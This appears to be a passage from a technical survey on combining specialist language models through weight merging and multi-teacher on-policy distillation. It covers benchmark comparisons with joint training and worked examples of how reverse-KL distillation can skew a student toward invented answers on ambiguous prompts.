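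None of the six experts is for writing. The retrieval expert is the closest to a factual one, but it is meant to stay faithful to documents, not to recall facts. Cohere improved writing style in a final "polishing" phase, training the merged model on preferences about tone and style alongside mathematics, code and instruction-following. The model therefore learns much of its style after the merge, in weights used for every kind of answer. In the HARPO experiment, the kind of prompt that came last seemed to have the most influence.

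The final model kept most of the code expert's ability. It scored 86.2 to the expert's 87.0 on a Python test, and 79.5 to 85.5 on a test of database queries. It did better than the expert at fixing real software bugs, scoring 26.8 to 23.4, though the polishing may explain that. Cohere's case for merging is largely practical, since separate teams could work in parallel and rebalance the model with little compute. Its account of merging includes no comparison with a jointly trained model, and none of the benchmarks its report lists by area test creative writing.

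### Distilling specialists into one student

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. With several specialists, the simplest approach is to have each one generate answers in its own field, then train the student on all the answers with the ordinary SFT loss. This produces a single set of weights without averaging those of the specialists.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used specialists for the model it released in December 2025. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes "reasoning, agent, and human alignment data distilled from specialists", followed by thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists five specialists for the experimental version that preceded it: reasoning, mathematics, coding, agentic coding and agentic search. The list doesn't explain how DeepSeek trained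 the model for writing and ordinary factual questions, though "human alignment" could cover both. Neither account reports creative and factual results separately or compares the method with joint training.

#### Learning from the student's own answers

A student that only copies its teachers' answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and a frozen specialist grades every token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, minimise this loss, averaged over the tokens of the student's own answers:

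L = Σᵥ π(v) · log[ π(v) / p_d(v) ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, π is the student's probability for a token and p_d is the probability from the specialist for field *d*. This is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, often called reverse KL. In the simplest version, each token the student actually wrote gets an advantage of

A = log p_d(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

Suppose the student gives "Yemen" 40% and "Ethiopia" 35% on the coffee line, and a factual specialist gives them 85% and 8%. The advantage is +0.75 if the student writes "Yemen" and −1.48 if it writes "Ethiopia". An ordinary reward would give the whole history one score, but this signal penalizes the specific word that was wrong. However, if the specialist gives a false date a high probability, the student will learn that date.

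Ma and colleagues also compared combined specialists with joint training, which Cohere's account of merging does not do. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then combined them in several ways. They scored each combined model by the share of the specialists' improvement it kept, averaged over the three fields.

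| Method | Improvement kept | Software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint RL on all three fields | 88% | 48.8% |
| RL on one field after another | 78% | 47.8% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% | 45.8% |
| Averaging the weights | 33% | 39.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 48.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 94% | 50.4% |

Plain averaging did badly and task arithmetic did much better, roughly as in the two-weight example. On-policy distillation came first, but joint training was close behind, and the two differed by only eight of the 500 problems on the software test. When specialists are available, interference evidently does not make joint training fail badly.

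Other evidence on joint training is mixed. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of this medical model found it hard to get good results in several fields at once with joint reinforcement learning, and switched to distillation. But in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), which compared the two methods on four kinds of reasoning puzzle, distillation quickly reached the specialists' average score of 44.7 and stopped there, as might be expected when a student is trained only to imitate its teachers. Joint training improved more slowly but ended higher, at 47.7.

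#### Which specialists developers train

The method has spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training experts separately, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and then distilling them into one model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller model that can run on a phone.

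| Model | Specialists named | Separate writer? | Separate factual specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Command A* | Code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual, long-context | No | Only for retrieved documents |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Reasoning, mathematics, coding, agentic coding, agentic search | None named | None named |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Mathematics, coding, agent tasks, instruction-following (given as examples) | None named | None named |
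| MiMo-V2-Flash | Mathematics, code, instruction-following, software engineering, tool use | None named | None named |
| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | Code, mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following | No | Yes |

MNN-Pocket is the most relevant example because it has a teacher for knowledge, but it has no teacher for stories, so we can't tell whether the two would have conflicted. The choice of specialists probably reflects what is easy to reward. A program can check a proof or run code, but training a story specialist requires a reward model or a rubric, with the weaknesses described earlier.

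### Several teachers for one answer

These systems usually send each prompt to a single teacher. MNN-Pocket chooses the teacher based on which dataset the prompt came from. *Motif 3* (2026) has seven specialists, and the student learns only from the chosen specialist's probabilities, with no separate reward to correct it. Using a single teacher doesn't suit a prompt such as a history of coffee told by a pig, where accuracy and storytelling both matter in the same answer.

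Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, train one teacher per reward instead of one per field. Each teacher learns from all the rewards but gives most of the weight to one of them. The student then writes answers and learns to match an average of the teachers' probabilities at every token:

p_mix(v) = Σₘ αₘ · pₘ(v)

L_total = L_joint + λ · Σₜ KL(p_mix ‖ π)

The αₘ are equal, and L_joint is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss that weights all the rewards equally. The researchers tested the method on two goals that conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over three sets of prompts:

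| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on both rewards | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| Student, imitation only | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
| Student, imitation and joint reward | 5.099 | 6.178 | 5.639 |

The final student nearly matched each teacher at its own specialty. But about two thirds of its gain over joint training came only after the researchers restored the joint reward, so specialisation and joint training seem to work best together. The same reward models trained and graded these models, which may have inflated all of their scores. On a Llama model, a newer way of combining rewards in a single run scored slightly higher than SMOPD (5.605 against 5.590).

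Averaging the teachers' probabilities would be risky for facts. Suppose an accuracy teacher gives the correct answer, "Yemen", a probability of 95% and a storytelling teacher gives it 45%. The average is 70%, so a student that matched it would name a wrong country 30% of the time, compared with 5% for the accuracy teacher. The joint reward might correct some of these errors if it could detect them.

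*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varies the teachers' influence from token to token. The researchers observed that, on average, a specialist differs more from a shared reference model on prompts in its own field, and they give more weight to the teacher that differs more. On one of their tests, this worked nearly as well as routing by label, without needing labels. An accuracy teacher could then have the most influence on dates and a storytelling teacher elsewhere. But a large difference doesn't prove expertise. A storytelling teacher that has learned to name vivid, specific places may differ most where the student needs a fact.

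Separate teachers still have to be balanced against each other. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, found that choosing the right teacher doesn't determine how strongly its feedback changes the student. Their improvement came mainly from reducing the weight of the instruction-following teacher, and well-chosen fixed weights worked about as well as their automatic method. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, add that a teacher's predictions can differ greatly from those of a student that is already as good. This seems especially likely for stories, where two equally good writers may choose quite different words.

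### Ambiguous prompts after the merge

Training the specialists separately can reduce interference, but the combined model still receives only the prompt, so it can't determine which Elena Marsh the user meant.

On-policy distillation may even make the guess more lopsided. Suppose 80% of the Elena Marsh prompts go to a story teacher that invents 99% of the time, and 20% go to a factual teacher that invents 1% of the time. If one early token settles the choice, the student's probability of inventing, *p*, minimises

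0.8 · KL(p ‖ 0.99) + 0.2 · KL(p ‖ 0.01)

Setting the derivative to zero gives odds of

p / (1 − p) = 99^0.8 · (1/99)^0.2 = 99^0.6 ≈ 15.8

so the student invents 94% of the time. Training on the teachers' written answers would give 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 79%. Reverse KL favours the larger group more strongly because it heavily penalises the student for giving probability to an answer that a teacher almost never gives. Nearly everyone who wanted the real marine biologist would get the invented one, although both teachers did their own jobs almost perfectly.

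Labels taken from the source dataset can also teach the wrong behaviour even when the prompt is clear. If a creative-writing collection includes a request for a true anecdote about Marie Curie, the story teacher grades the answer, though the request calls for facts. Keeping the specialists separate would avoid the merge, but a user or a classifier would again have to choose between them.
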